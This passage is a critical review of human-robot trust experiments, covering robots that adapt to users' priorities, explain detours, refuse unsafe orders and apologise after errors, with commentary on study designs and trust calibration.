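The University of Michigan's *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives* (2024) describes a study in which trust improved when the robot adapted. It says the study also demonstrated better team performance, but the results don't support this. With adaptation, performance was about 6 points higher in one experiment and 6 points lower in the other. Neither difference was significant, and the samples were too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction.

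Bhat and colleagues convincingly explain the flat result. Players could see the drone's reading and the search times, which usually gave them enough information to decide without help, so they made similar choices with all three robots. Only the adapting robot learned to recommend what they were going to do anyway. Agreement therefore rose from 28 sites to 36 largely because the robot changed its recommendations to match the players' choices.

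### Why misalignment mattered mainly in dangerous towns

In the simulations, Bhat and colleagues varied the simulated person's weights, the robot's weights, and the share of sites with a threat. Misaligned weights did little damage to trust when 30% of sites had a threat, but a lot when 70% did.

The trust rule explains why. Suppose a robot with a weight of 0.5 advises a person with a weight of 0.7 to go in directly. This advice counts as a success at an empty site, where it saves time, but as a failure at a site with a gunman, where the person would have preferred the vehicle. The robot fails at about 30% of sites in the safer town and 70% in the more dangerous one. A cautious robot paired with someone in a hurry has a similar problem, because it mostly recommends the vehicle where the drone has detected a threat. At empty sites they both want to go straight in, so their difference in priorities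 never shows.

Trust was also generally low when the robot and the person were both extremely cautious, even though their priorities matched perfectly. The robot recommends whatever is best on average, but the simulated person judges each recommendation by what turned out to be inside. With a weight of 0.9, an unnecessary deployment carries a penalty of 1 and an injury a penalty of 9, so frequent false alarms are worth accepting to avoid injuries. The trust rule still counts each false alarm as a failure, regardless of its small penalty. A person who judged the robot this way would undertrust it even when it was following their priorities exactly.

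These results follow from rules the researchers programmed, so they are predictions about people, not observations. The experiment with 24 students, where over half of the sites had a threat, fits the prediction for dangerous towns. Nobody in these studies played in a safe town with a misaligned robot, so the claim that misalignment matters less there is untested.

### When a robot misjudges someone's attitude to risk

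Adopting the wrong priorities did hurt performance in a study where the person could not simply overrule the robot. Mason Smith and Wenlong Zhang, writing in *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop collection edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), analysed data from 38 people who each played seven risky pursuit games with a robot. The robot planned for either a cautious or a risk-seeking partner, using cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics of how people's choices under risk depart from maximising the average payoff. Its assumption about the partner was right in half of the conditions and wrong in the rest.

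When the robot was wrong, teams earned less, completed fewer games and took longer. They also took more risks if the person was cautious and fewer if the person was risk-seeking. People rated the mistaken robot as less trustworthy, and their trust declined over time. This change in trust was at least in the right direction, since the teams did perform worse.

It is less clear that the robot had misjudged people's attitude to risk. Smith and Zhang tried to make people cautious by telling them that a large penalty was likely, and risk-seeking by telling them that a small penalty was unlikely. They excluded eight people who didn't respond as intended. The instructions changed what participants believed about the game, and someone can avoid a likely penalty without being cautious by nature. The experiment also didn't include a robot that made neither assumption, so it cannot separate the benefit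 of a correct guess from the harm of a wrong one. Smith and Zhang (2025), *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, later added part of that comparison in a simulation without human participants. An agent that could reason about partners with unknown attitudes to risk coordinated with them better than one that assumed they were rational.

### Does the adapting robot deserve the extra trust?

Some of the extra trust in Bhat's adapting robot is warranted, because its recommendations suit the player better. But it is no better at detecting gunmen, and it estimates players' priorities only from their choices. Suppose a player with a weight of 0.6 doesn't believe the drone's report of a 40% chance of a threat, thinks the real figure is 80%, and uses the vehicle. At 40%, that choice makes sense only for someone with a weight above 0.71, so the robot's estimate shifts towards greater caution. The robot wrongly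 treats a disagreement about the facts as a difference in values. Its next recommendations will suit the player better, and the player may well trust it more for confirming a mistaken belief.

Because the performance score used each player's own weights, it could not show when a player's priorities served the mission badly. For a player with a weight of 0.9 on health, a mission that ends with 95% health and 90% of the time gone scores 86.5, while one that ends with 70% health and half the time gone scores 68. For a commander who values health and time equally, the second mission is better, with a score of 60 against 52.5. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that a person's values may not be the best ones for the task, and suggest that robots look for a middle ground, particularly with extremely cautious people. They have not built or tested such a compromise.

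Whether a robot should compromise depends on who bears the consequences. A soldier has a strong claim to decide how much danger to accept, but a weaker one if other people are waiting for the town to be cleared. The University of Michigan's example of a rehabilitation robot that sets a patient's exercises is harder, because the same person feels the pain of exercising now and the effects of exercising too little later. If the robot learns from each day's choices that the patient wants to avoid pain, it may prescribe too little exercise. The patient's trust could then rise as the recovery slows. That would be overtrust if the patient is relying on the robot for recovery, even though the robot has learned the patient's daily preferences correctly.

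If a robot announced that it had adopted a person's priorities, the person could at least discount its agreement. It could say that it recommends the vehicle because the player has favoured safety so far, and that it puts the chance of a threat at 30%. But talk about values can also impress people when it isn't based on anything the robot has learned about them. In *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues, 2025), 17 people matched words to pictures alongside two robot heads, whose answers were scripted and which learned nothing about the participants. One related the pictures to human experience, saying for instance how wonderful it is to have someone taking care of you, while the other commented on things like the colours. People rated the first as more loyal, but their choices showed no clear preference for its advice.

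## A robot that takes an unexpected route and says why

A robot can share a person's goal but pursue it in a way the person did not expect, and a sensible change of plan may then look like a fault. In *The Journey or the Destination*, Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) tested whether a short explanation protects trust when this happens, and whether it still helps if the new plan fails.

Eighty-two people, mostly university students, each followed a four-legged robot through a virtual military mission. They had to stay close to the robot, count barrels that might be bombs, and reach a drop zone with it before a helicopter arrived with supplies. Participants first saw the planned route on a map and were told to follow it strictly, because the helicopter pilot was using the same plan. The training mission went as planned and crossed a bridge. In the real mission, the robot left the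 route and headed towards the river, which was still out of sight, so participants could not see why.

The experiment had a two-by-two design, with four groups that differed in the robot's transparency and the mission's outcome. Half of the participants had a robot that never spoke. The other half heard regular updates, and at the turn the robot said that it had detected a faster route because the river had dried up. At the riverbed, half of the participants in each transparency condition read that they had crossed it and arrived two minutes early. The rest read that quicksand had blocked the way, the supplies were lost and the mission had failed.

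Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness on a seven-point scale before the turn, just after it, and just before and just after learning the outcome. The questions covered its ability (whether it was competent), integrity (whether it was honest) and benevolence (whether it would act in the participant's interest). Kox and colleagues could not measure reliance, because participants had to follow the robot whatever they thought of it.

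### After the turn and after the outcome

The average rating fell from 5.1 to 4.6 after the turn because ratings of the silent robot dropped, while ratings of the explaining robot stayed level. The explaining robot was rated 1.2 points higher than the silent one just after the turn, 1.0 higher before the outcome and 0.8 higher at the end. The outcome mattered more than the explanation, since robots that succeeded were rated 1.6 points higher at the end than robots that failed.

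These averages imply roughly the following final ratings, if the explanation was worth as much after a failure as after a success.

| | Mission succeeded | Mission failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot explained the turn** | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| **Robot stayed silent** | 4.9 | 3.3 |

That assumption fits the results. Kox and colleagues had expected failure to reduce trust more after an unexplained turn, but it reduced trust in both robots by about the same amount. The explanation therefore seems to have helped even when the team missed its goal, although with about 20 people in each group, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. Final trust was about 0.8 points higher in the silent robot that succeeded than in the explaining robot that failed, but this difference was not statistically significant.

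Ratings of ability and integrity both followed this pattern, with stronger effects on ability. Neither the turn nor the explanation had an overall effect on ratings of benevolence, which is reasonable because a risky shortcut is weak evidence that a robot means someone harm. People whose mission succeeded rated the robot as more benevolent, but they had already done so before the turn, when everyone's mission had been the same, so part of that gap was probably chance.

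The silent group heard no voice, so the voice itself could have raised the ratings. Kox and colleagues reply that the same voice made no difference during training, when everything went to plan. This is a good argument against a general effect of speech, but it doesn't show which part of the message mattered. No group heard the robot announce only "right turn", which would also have shown that the turn was deliberate.

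### When a reason is good evidence

The explanation did not improve the robot's decision, so it could make people's trust better calibrated only if those who got no explanation had mistaken a sensible decision for a fault. Kox and colleagues did not compare the ratings with any measure of how good the robot's decisions were.

How much a robot's reason should reassure someone depends on how likely a faulty robot would be to give it. Suppose half of all unexpected turns are faults. If a working robot gives a reason that fits its surroundings 90% of the time and a faulty one 10% of the time, hearing such a reason cuts the chance of a fault from 50% to 10%. If the faulty robot's software produces such reasons just as often as a working robot's, the chance stays at 50%. In the failed missions, the robot's reason was partly wrong because the riverbed had not fully dried up. There was no sign that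 people who had heard this reason marked the robot down more for failing than people who had heard nothing.

In *Explanations and trust* (2023), 148 people watched videos of a search robot that first followed its planned path and later left it. After each search, the robot and its human partner held a debriefing. Trust fell after the change of path, and so did ratings of ability, benevolence and integrity. They fell least when the robot's explanation for the change showed awareness of its environment, which is a kind of explanation that a faulty robot is less likely to get right. Viewers also assigned more responsibility to the robot and less to the human.

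### Explaining in advance, or only when asked

A robot's supervisor can also learn what to expect before the robot sets off. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, asked 60 people to play the video game Snake while a small Cozmo robot drove across a map beside them. Players had to press a button whenever the robot entered a certain kind of square, such as one showing a comet on a map of space. The experimenter told half of them that the robot was programmed to avoid those squares. Everyone supervised three journeys of about a minute, each on a different map. The robot made no error on one journey and entered one of those squares on each of the other two.

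Players could not pause the game, so watching the robot should have made them play more slowly or badly. Rosenthal and Carter therefore used players' performance to estimate how willing they were to leave the robot unwatched, which they call neglect tolerance. They recorded key presses and lost games in the ten seconds before and after each point where an error could occur. The measure is indirect because nobody recorded where the players were looking. Players also answered questions about trust after each journey.

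| | Performance in the game | Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| **When the robot made an error** | Slower key presses, but no significant change in their number or in lost games | Lower trust, confidence and perceived reliability |
| **When people knew the rule in advance** | More key presses and fewer lost games on the first two maps, but not on the third | No overall difference in trust |

Players reported clearly lower trust and played more slowly when the robot made errors, although Rosenthal and Carter say in their introduction that the questionnaires missed the errors. The slower play is weaker evidence of lost trust, because players had to reach for a button to report an error, which alone would interrupt the game.

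The explanation affected the game but not reported trust. Rosenthal and Carter conclude that questionnaires are too insensitive to detect small changes. That may be true, but the advance explanation could also have made the supervisor's job easier to understand, which would free attention for the game without changing trust. The effect on the game is also uncertain, because it appeared as a change in pattern across the maps and the direct comparisons between groups were not significant. Everyone saw the maps in the same order, so the effect may have faded because of the third map and not because people had got used to the robot.

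If the explanation did lead people to watch the robot less, they had poor grounds for doing so, because it broke its supposed rule on two journeys out of three. Any drop in attention did no harm in this task, since people in both groups reported errors quickly. People also used the rule to judge what they saw. Those who knew the rule and saw the robot break it rated the robot as more "malfunctioning" than people who saw no error did, and the ratings from those who saw an error without knowing the rule fell in between.

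A robot can also explain only on request, which spares people reasons they don't want. Chiou, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Human–Robot Teaming*, tried this in a Wizard of Oz study in which participants followed a search robot's video feed and mapped a damaged building. In pilot tests, most people never asked the robot for information, so the researchers trained one group to ask. This group exchanged more messages than people whose robot volunteered a reason for every change of plan, but their performance and shared awareness of the situation did not improve. The researchers found that teams did best with a moderate amount of explanation and a robot that offered information unprompted.

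### A robot that claims to know the best way

A statement that a robot volunteers also needs to contain useful information. Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017), in *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied a robot called HERB that helps a person carry a table out of a room. The pair can turn the table so that the robot faces either the door or the room. Facing the door is better because the robot's sensors can then detect the exit. The 151 participants did the task online, choosing a direction and watching videos. They did not know about the sensors, and the researchers made the worse direction look shorter. If the person and the robot chose opposite directions, the table did not move.

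The robot decides whether to insist, speak or give way using a version of the planning method behind the scouting robot's advice. It estimates a person's adaptability, α, the probability that they will switch to its direction after a silent disagreement. It separately estimates their compliance, the probability that they will follow a spoken command. The better way of carrying the table earns a reward of 20 and the worse way 15, and each step of delay reduces the reward by 10%.

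A simplified decision shows how this works. If the robot gives way at once, it gets 15. If it insists for one more step, it gets 0.9 × 20 = 18 if the person switches. If the person doesn't switch and the robot then gives way, it gets 0.9 × 15 = 13.5. Insisting is therefore better when:

18α + 13.5(1 − α) > 15

This is true when α is above one-third. The robot gives way to stubborn people. Nikolaidis and colleagues intend this to keep those people's trust, but the reward depends only on the result and the delay.

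Each row shows how many people ended up turning the table the robot's way. The last row comes from a follow-up with 52 people that tested a more assertive wording.

| What the robot could do besides push in its own direction | People who adapted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
| Say "I think I know the best way of doing the task" | 79% |
| Say "Let's rotate the table clockwise" | 100% |
| Say "I know the best way of doing the task" | 90% |

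The command worked significantly better than silence or "I think I know the best way". The increase from 60% to 79% was not significant, and neither was the increase from 79% to 90% when the robot dropped "I think".

Nikolaidis and colleagues also asked people to rate the robot's trustworthiness on a five-point scale. Ratings of the commanding robot and the silent one were equivalent to within half a point. The researchers could not show the same for the robot that said it thought it knew best, and concluded that it had failed to retain people's trust. This conclusion is too strong, because failing to show that two ratings are close does not show that one is lower. Participants' comments are better evidence that some of them did not believe the robot. One wrote that it "thinks that he knows better than me", and another wondered whether it was "programmed to oppose me". In the follow-up, one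 participant trusted the robot less because they thought it was wrong.

Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that people doubted the claim because they could not check it and it gave no reason why the robot's way was better. They propose that a more informative robot could have said that it couldn't see the door with its front camera, but they did not test this. Some people who received the command worked out a reason, including one who guessed correctly that the robot "wanted to see the doorway".

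The command's perfect score shows that people complied, but they may not have agreed with it. The robot's way was better, so following it was the right choice. The study had no condition in which the robot was wrong, so it is unknown whether people would have followed a bad command just as readily.

### A robot that refuses an order

A robot that knows something its user does not may have to refuse an order instead of finding another way to carry it out. *Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction* (Briggs and Wasylyshyn, 2025) calls this situation epistemic misalignment. The robot disobeys because its information indicates that the person would not have given the order if they had known the same facts.

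Briggs and Wasylyshyn analysed answers from 55 volunteers at two US Navy centres, who read about a remote worker testing two warehouse robots. Both robots carried out an ordinary order. The worker then told each to put a pallet in a spot that happened to be in front of an emergency exit. One robot said "Okay" and blocked the exit. The other said it couldn't, because blocking an emergency exit would violate safety regulations.

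| Average rating | Obedient robot | Refusing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in its performance (0–5) | 3.62 | 4.27 |
| Moral trust (0–5) | 3.46 | 4.26 |
| Intention to rely on it (1–7) | 2.86 | 4.38 |
| "Trustworthy" (0–5) | 2.84 | 3.75 |

All of these differences were significant. On another questionnaire, people rated the refusing robot as slightly less predictable than the obedient one. Although they trusted the refusing robot more, they wanted a good way to monitor its decisions just as much.

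The higher trust was reasonable, because the refusal was correct. But the volunteers had read that the exit was there, so they already knew the refusal was justified. A worker who thinks the floor is clear would be harder to win over. The experiment also did not separate the effect of the refusal from that of the explanation. Some of the largest differences were in whether the robot gave feedback and appropriate information, and a robot that blocked the exit but warned the worker might have scored well on those too. Briggs and Wasylyshyn acknowledge that they did not test mistaken refusals, which could cancel out the benefit.

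Their later work, *Beyond Justification* (2026), is about refusals in which a robot adds constructive elaborations to its reason. Which reason the robot gives also matters. *Stealing Is Wrong… and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, by Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, considers orders that are both wrong and beyond a robot's ability. If the robot says only that it can't carry out the order, the person might reasonably look for a more capable robot that can.

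### Disagreements about facts, methods and goals

Whether an explanation can settle a disagreement depends on what the disagreement is about.

| Disagreement | Example | What an explanation can do |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Is there an exit behind the pallet? | Settle it, if the person can check the claim or has good reason to trust the robot's perception |
| Method | Which way should the table turn? | Settle it, if it supplies a fact that favours one method for a goal they share |
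| Goals | Should the robot finish its task or keep its distance? | Reveal the conflict, but not decide which goal should come first |

Kox and colleagues' robot disagreed with the planned method only because it had newer information about the river. A robot's goals can also seem to conflict with a person's because the person is missing a fact. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game in which a robot helped put out some of the fires. Halfway through, the robot failed to come for 30 seconds because it was helping someone out of the building, out of the player's sight. It told half of the players "I'm busy" and the others that it had to help someone evacuate first.

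On a ten-point scale, average trust fell at once from 8.1 to 4.3 when the robot said "I'm busy" and from 8.0 to 4.7 when it gave the reason. By the end of the game, trust had recovered to 6.2 with "I'm busy" and 7.9 with the reason. Unlike in the military mission, giving the reason did not prevent the initial drop, plausibly because the player still had a fire to deal with and no help, whereas the robot in the military mission was still working towards the participant's goal. A longer questionnaire before and after the game gives less support for the recovery, since scores fell by 6.4 points out of 100 with "I'm busy" and 5.8 with the reason.

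These players couldn't check the robot's reason, yet it seems to have helped. That suggests "I know the best way" was weak mainly because it lacked information, and less because nobody could verify it. So a false story about an evacuation would probably have restored trust just as well.

Some conflicts remain even when everyone knows the facts. In *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interactions*, Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid (2025) seated 20 people inside a taped line and told them that no robot should cross it. A Pepper robot then had to come within about half a metre to scan a sheet of paper. In some trials it asked permission to cross, and in others it crossed without asking. It gave a reason in half of the trials of each kind.

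People trusted the robot much more when it asked for permission to cross the line (p < 0.001), but giving reasons made no significant difference (p = 0.491). When the robot crossed without permission, it explained why only afterwards, which several participants said was too late. But a reason given along with the request for permission did not raise trust either, so timing cannot fully explain the result. One participant said that the reason might have eased the discomfort but did not make the robot's behaviour acceptable. People could believe that the robot needed the information and still want it to stay behind the line, and asking let them decide which mattered more. With only 20 participants, the experiment could have missed a small benefit from explanations, but probably not one as large as the benefit of asking.

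## A robot teammate that explains and apologises after a mistake

A robot can ask permission or explain a detour before anyone gets hurt, but once its advice has led someone into danger, it can only try to restore their trust. Researchers call the harmful event a "trust violation" and the attempt to recover from it "trust repair". In *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI*, Esterwood and Robert write that studies of robots' apologies, denials, explanations and promises are so scattered that it is largely unknown whether these strategies work.

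Esther Kox, a researcher at the Dutch institute TNO, has run one of the more systematic series of experiments on this question. Kox's dissertation, *Maintaining Human-AI Trust* (2025), distinguishes trust repair that starts before an error, such as admitting uncertainty, from repair that follows it. It also separates messages that inform from messages that express feeling, such as "I am sorry". Kox considers repair most relevant when people trust a machine too little, because some loss of trust after a mistake is a sensible reaction.

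Three of the experiments follow the same sequence. An artificial teammate gives good advice, then advice that leads the participant into a hazard. It usually comments on what went wrong before giving a third piece of advice. Participants rate their trust after the first advice, after the hazard, and after the third advice but before they know whether it was right.

### Explanation and regret after a missed enemy

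In *Trust repair in human-agent teams*, Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues (2021) asked 66 people, mostly students, to return to a base camp in a video game. They were short of ammunition and had to avoid enemies. A researcher in the next room secretly controlled the robot that accompanied them. The robot first told them, correctly, to take shelter. Later it said it detected no enemies and advised them to move forward, but they ran into a shouting enemy whom they had to shoot before they could go on.

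Shortly afterwards the robot told all participants, "The advice I gave you was wrong." Some heard nothing more. Others also heard an explanation, an expression of regret ("I am really sorry") or both. The explanation was that the enemy was carrying an ally's weapon, which had led the robot to the wrong conclusion. The robot then reported enemies again and advised taking shelter.

On a seven-point scale, average trust fell from 5.06 to 4.01 after the encounter and recovered to 4.44 by the end. The recovery differed between the groups.

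| What the robot added to its admission | People | Did trust recover? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 | Not significantly (p = 0.199) |
| Explanation | 18 | Not significantly (p = 0.142) |
| Regret | 16 | Marginally (p = 0.056) |
| Explanation and regret | 18 | Yes (p < 0.001) |

Kox and colleagues conclude that regret was crucial. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears in the table, because the groups' trust already differed before the robot said anything about its mistake. People about to hear both an explanation and regret had lost more trust than those who would hear only one, so they had more room to recover. An unusually low average also tends to rise when people are measured again. The group that heard both still ended up with slightly less trust than the group that heard only the admission.

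The messages also had no detectable effect on whether people intended to take the robot's advice. Regardless of the message, their stated likelihood of following it was 5.85 for the first advice, 6.09 for the second and 4.43 for the third. Some of that drop looks like undertrust, because the robot's failure to notice an enemy is a poor reason to doubt it when it reports finding enemies.

In the debriefing, some participants found the explanation reassuring, while others became uneasy when they learned that the robot was working at the limit of its abilities. Both reactions make sense, because the explanation excused one error but also showed how the next might happen.

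### Uncertainty beforehand and an apology afterwards

In *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* (Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt, 2022), the teammate was a small drone that scouted abandoned houses. Because of the pandemic, the researchers replaced a planned virtual-reality experiment with online videos, filmed from the viewpoint of someone walking through the rooms. They recruited 64 civilians and, through the Dutch Ministry of Defence, 65 military personnel.

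Everyone watched two searches, each with a different drone, only one of which stated its certainty. On the first floor, the drone correctly warned of danger (with 80% certainty, if it gave a figure). On the second, it wrongly reported that the way was clear (70%), and the viewer came upon a thief, who ran off, or a smoking bomb, which turned out to be defective. For half of the participants, the drone then blamed a faulty camera signal or faulty object detection by a camera, and added, "I am sorry this put you in danger." For the other half, it said nothing. On the third floor, it reported that the way was clear (75%).

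These are the average trust ratings on a six-point scale, across all versions of the drone.

| Participants | Before the error | After the error | After the apology or silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians | 4.45 | 2.73 | 3.29 |
| Military | 4.19 | 2.71 | 3.43 |

Among civilians, trust rose by 0.80 points after the robot apologised and by 0.34 when it stayed silent. So more than two-fifths of the recovery after an apology might have happened without one. Kox and colleagues suggest that people were reassured simply because nothing else went wrong.

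The apology had no significant effect on the military participants, whose trust recovered anyway. In a debriefing, some of them said that soldiers readily admit "I was wrong" but rarely say "I am sorry", which could explain the result. However, the researchers did not test whether the apology's effect differed between the two samples, and it may have differed little even though it was significant in only one. The apology also combined regret with an explanation, so it is impossible to tell how the soldiers responded to each part.

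Both samples trusted the drone more overall when it stated its certainty. Before the error, civilians trusted the drone equally with or without a certainty figure, but afterwards they rated their trust 0.43 points higher if it had given one. This smaller loss of trust was reasonable if the figures were accurate, because a stated certainty of 70% implies that three in ten such reports will be wrong, while reports without a figure gave no indication that they could be mistaken.

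But the figures came from a script and varied only between 70% and 80%. Unlike the scouting robot's confidence, they did not drop sharply when the advice was wrong, so they could make an error less surprising but did little to help people spot one.

### Harm by error and harm by choice

When a robot apologises for a faulty camera, it implies that it was at least trying to keep its partner safe. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, tested what happens when the robot has put another goal ahead of its partner's safety. Their 44 participants, mostly Dutch students, scouted for enemy troops in two virtual missions and were told to be thorough and quick. A partner with an explosives sensor led the way. For half of the participants the partner was a four-legged robot, and for the rest it was a human soldier controlled by someone they had met in person.

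In each mission, the partner first steered participants past an explosive. After its second instruction, another explosive went off a few metres ahead, without hurting anyone. In one mission, the partner then admitted that it had advised them incorrectly and said, "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." In the other, it said that it had advised the quickest route because they "had to keep moving" and were losing time. Both times, it acknowledged that it had exposed them to danger. The order of the missions varied.

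Participants rated the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 5. These averages combine human and robot partners.

| Rating | Partner's account | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Error | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Ability | Choice | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence | Error | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Benevolence | Choice | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
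| Integrity | Error | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Integrity | Choice | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Ratings of benevolence and integrity returned almost to their starting levels after the error account. After the choice account, integrity ratings stayed low and benevolence ratings fell further. Participants also liked the partner less when it had made a choice, but they were not significantly less willing to take it on another mission.

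The explosion did not show whether the partner had been unable to protect the participant or had decided not to. Blaming the sensor rules out the second possibility, so participants have no further reason to suspect the partner's motives. Explaining that the partner chose speed over their safety confirms the suspicion, and a partner that made this choice once will presumably make it again whenever time is short. An explanation can only restore trust if the listener accepts the reason, so a clearer explanation of this choice had to damage trust more.

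That fall in perceived benevolence may be the experiment's best result for trust calibration, because participants had assumed that their safety came first and learned that it did not. A vaguer or more flattering account could have kept their trust higher but left them wrong about the partner. Kox and colleagues note that the partner revealed its priorities only halfway through the mission, which may have seemed dishonest, and suggest that stating them at the start might soften the reaction. Soldiers might also accept the trade-off more readily than students.

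The two accounts differed in wording as well as in the cause they gave. The partner said "I failed" only when it blamed the sensor, which sounds like taking responsibility, while it followed its admission about the quick route with a "but". A partner that admitted it had been wrong to put speed first might have done better. The study also had no partner that stayed silent, so ability ratings could have risen partly because time passed without another explosion. The passage of time cannot explain the gap in benevolence ratings between the two accounts, since both followed the same event.

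Participants rated human and robot partners about the same throughout. Intentions mattered for both, although earlier research had suggested that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their results. The comparison was weak, with 22 people per group and two game characters that could only give instructions. Participants rated even the human only 2.7 out of 5 for human-likeness, compared with 2.2 for the robot.

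*Would You Trust Me Now?*, a laboratory study by Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, also found a split between competence and motives. A robot's failures of competence reduced trust in its performance, while failures of integrity damaged moral trust more. After either kind of failure, people felt more uncomfortable if the robot denied responsibility than if it apologised or offered compensation.

### A sad face, an apology and a later success

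The teammates in these three experiments existed only on a screen and had no chance to correct a mistake. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) used a real four-legged robot with an arm and a small display for a face. It helped 30 students with two tasks modelled on construction work: fetching foam blocks for a wall and counting the bricks left in storage. In each task, the robot first succeeded and showed a happy face. It then failed, showed a sad face, apologised aloud and asked for a second chance.

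Before seeing the robot work, participants gave it an average trust score of 65.3 out of 100.

| Moment | Trust when fetching blocks | Trust when counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After the success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After the failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a pause to reflect | 65.2 | 61.0 |

After the robot apologised, people regained 44% of the trust they had lost in the first task and 38% in the second. The robot's next success raised trust about as much as the apology did. Trust fell by 19.5 points after the failed delivery, rose by 8.6 after the apology, fell by 0.4 during the pause, and rose by 9.0 when the robot counted the bricks correctly. This left trust 2.3 points below its level before the failure.

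That division is only approximate. The later success came in a different task and with another happy face. Naderi and colleagues say they randomised the order of the tasks, but they present the results as if delivery always came first. More importantly, every participant received the apology. Some of the 8.6 points might have come back without it, as they did with the silent drone, and the design cannot separate the effect of the words from that of the sad face. No one measured how trust changed when the robot corrected its original mistake, so the value of a visible correction remains unknown.

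On the individual questions, agreement that the robot met the needs of the task fell from 86 to 41 after the failed delivery. After the apology, ratings of its warmth and communication returned to the high 70s, but ratings of its competence reached only the low 60s. People seem to have found the robot pleasant to deal with but still not very dependable, which was reasonable given what they had seen.

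After one failure, 90% of participants would have given the robot another task, but only 63% would have after two, even though it had apologised both times. Participants with negative attitudes to robots said that immediate action is worth more than an apology on a noisy building site. Trust fell further after the first apology among the five most pessimistic participants, though that is too few people to establish a pattern.

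### When restored trust is justified

None of these apologies made the robot more reliable, so regained trust is an improvement only for people whose trust had fallen too low. Suppose a drone is right in 80% of its reports, and two people who work with it, Anna and Ben, estimate its accuracy at three points.

| Person | Before an error | After the error | After an apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 95% | 50% | 75% |
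| Ben | 95% | 80% | 90% |

The apology raises Anna's estimate of the drone's accuracy from 30 percentage points too low to 5 too low. It also raises Ben's estimate, which was exactly right, by 10 points, so he now overtrusts the drone. A researcher who averaged their estimates would see trust recover from 65% to 82.5%, close to the drone's accuracy, and would miss that Ben's estimate had become less accurate.

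How much one error should lower trust depends on how much the person already knew about the robot. After another mistake, someone who has seen a robot be right 80 times in 100 should lower their estimate of its reliability only from 80% to 79%, while someone who has seen it be right four times in five should lower theirs to 67%. Kox's participants had seen each partner give good advice only once before the hazard, so their steep loss of trust was not obviously an overreaction that needed repair.

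A good explanation can justify some recovery of trust by showing that the error is unlikely to happen again. The robot that misidentified an enemy carrying an ally's weapon gave such a reason, but the explanation alone did not significantly restore trust. The explanations in the other two experiments were closer to warnings. The drone called the next floor clear while its faulty camera was still unrepaired, and the guide, whose job was to detect explosives, had a sensor too weak to detect them. People who took these reasons literally should have become more cautious, yet civilians' trust in the drone rose more than it did after silence, and ratings of the guide's ability went up. Some participants apparently blamed the sensor rather than the robot, but that distinction is of little use to someone about to follow the robot.

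Speech can protect trust even when it doesn't explain the fault. Krantz, Balkenius and Johansson (2022), in *Using Speech to Reduce Loss of Trust in Humanoid Social Robots*, showed 227 people videos of a robot that looked either at an object or in a random direction. Looking in a random direction reduced trust in a mute robot, but made no significant difference when the robot then recited facts about the object. Krantz and colleagues suggest that speech made the robot seem more intelligent. Viewers may also have had a better reason to trust the speaking robot, since a robot that can describe an object has presumably recognised it, even if it was looking elsewhere. The speaking and mute robots appeared in separate experiments with different cover stories, so the comparison is only suggestive.

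To distinguish justified from unjustified trust repair, a study would have to ask people how likely the robot's next advice is to be right and compare their answers with its actual accuracy. It would have to ask before the error, after the error and after the repair message. It would also need a group that receives no repair message, to measure how much trust recovers without one. Ideally, robots of different reliability would give the same apology, because a message that raises trust in all of them equally would not help people decide which one to trust. Participants would also have to be free to follow or ignore the robot's later advice, some of which would have to be wrong.

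| Study | Group without an apology or explanation | Known accuracy to compare with trust | Later choices that could be right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kox and colleagues, explanation and regret | Yes, but it heard an admission | No | No, only stated willingness |
| Kox and colleagues, uncertainty and apology | Yes | No | No |
| Kox and colleagues, error or choice | No | No | No |
| Naderi and colleagues, face and voice | No | No | No, only willingness to give a second chance |

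Kox acknowledges the lack of behavioural data as a limitation of the whole dissertation. Kox also tried a virtual maze in which people could ignore a drone's directions, but technical problems and unexpectedly low compliance left too little usable data.

The scouting missions with the American military students come closer than any of these, because the robots' accuracy was known and the students could overrule them. In those missions, a robot's promise to improve raised trust only slightly, if at all, and did not help the students make better decisions.

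## A robot dog that pays attention but performs badly

A robot that pays close attention to its partner may lose less trust when it performs badly. *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (Manor, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) tested how attention and competence combine to affect cognitive trust, the belief that a robot is reliable and able to do its tasks accurately. The paper distinguishes this from affective trust, the sense that a robot is caring and emotionally close.

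Eighty undergraduates at an Israeli university each teamed up with a Unitree Go2, a 15-kilogram robot dog, in an outdoor area 30 metres square. They had to decipher the message "Good day", written in an unfamiliar code. Ten cubes lay among bushes and building materials. Each cube showed which letter a symbol stood for, but only five had symbols that the message used. The student and the dog took turns looking for a cube until the student had worked out the message. A researcher indoors secretly controlled the dog.

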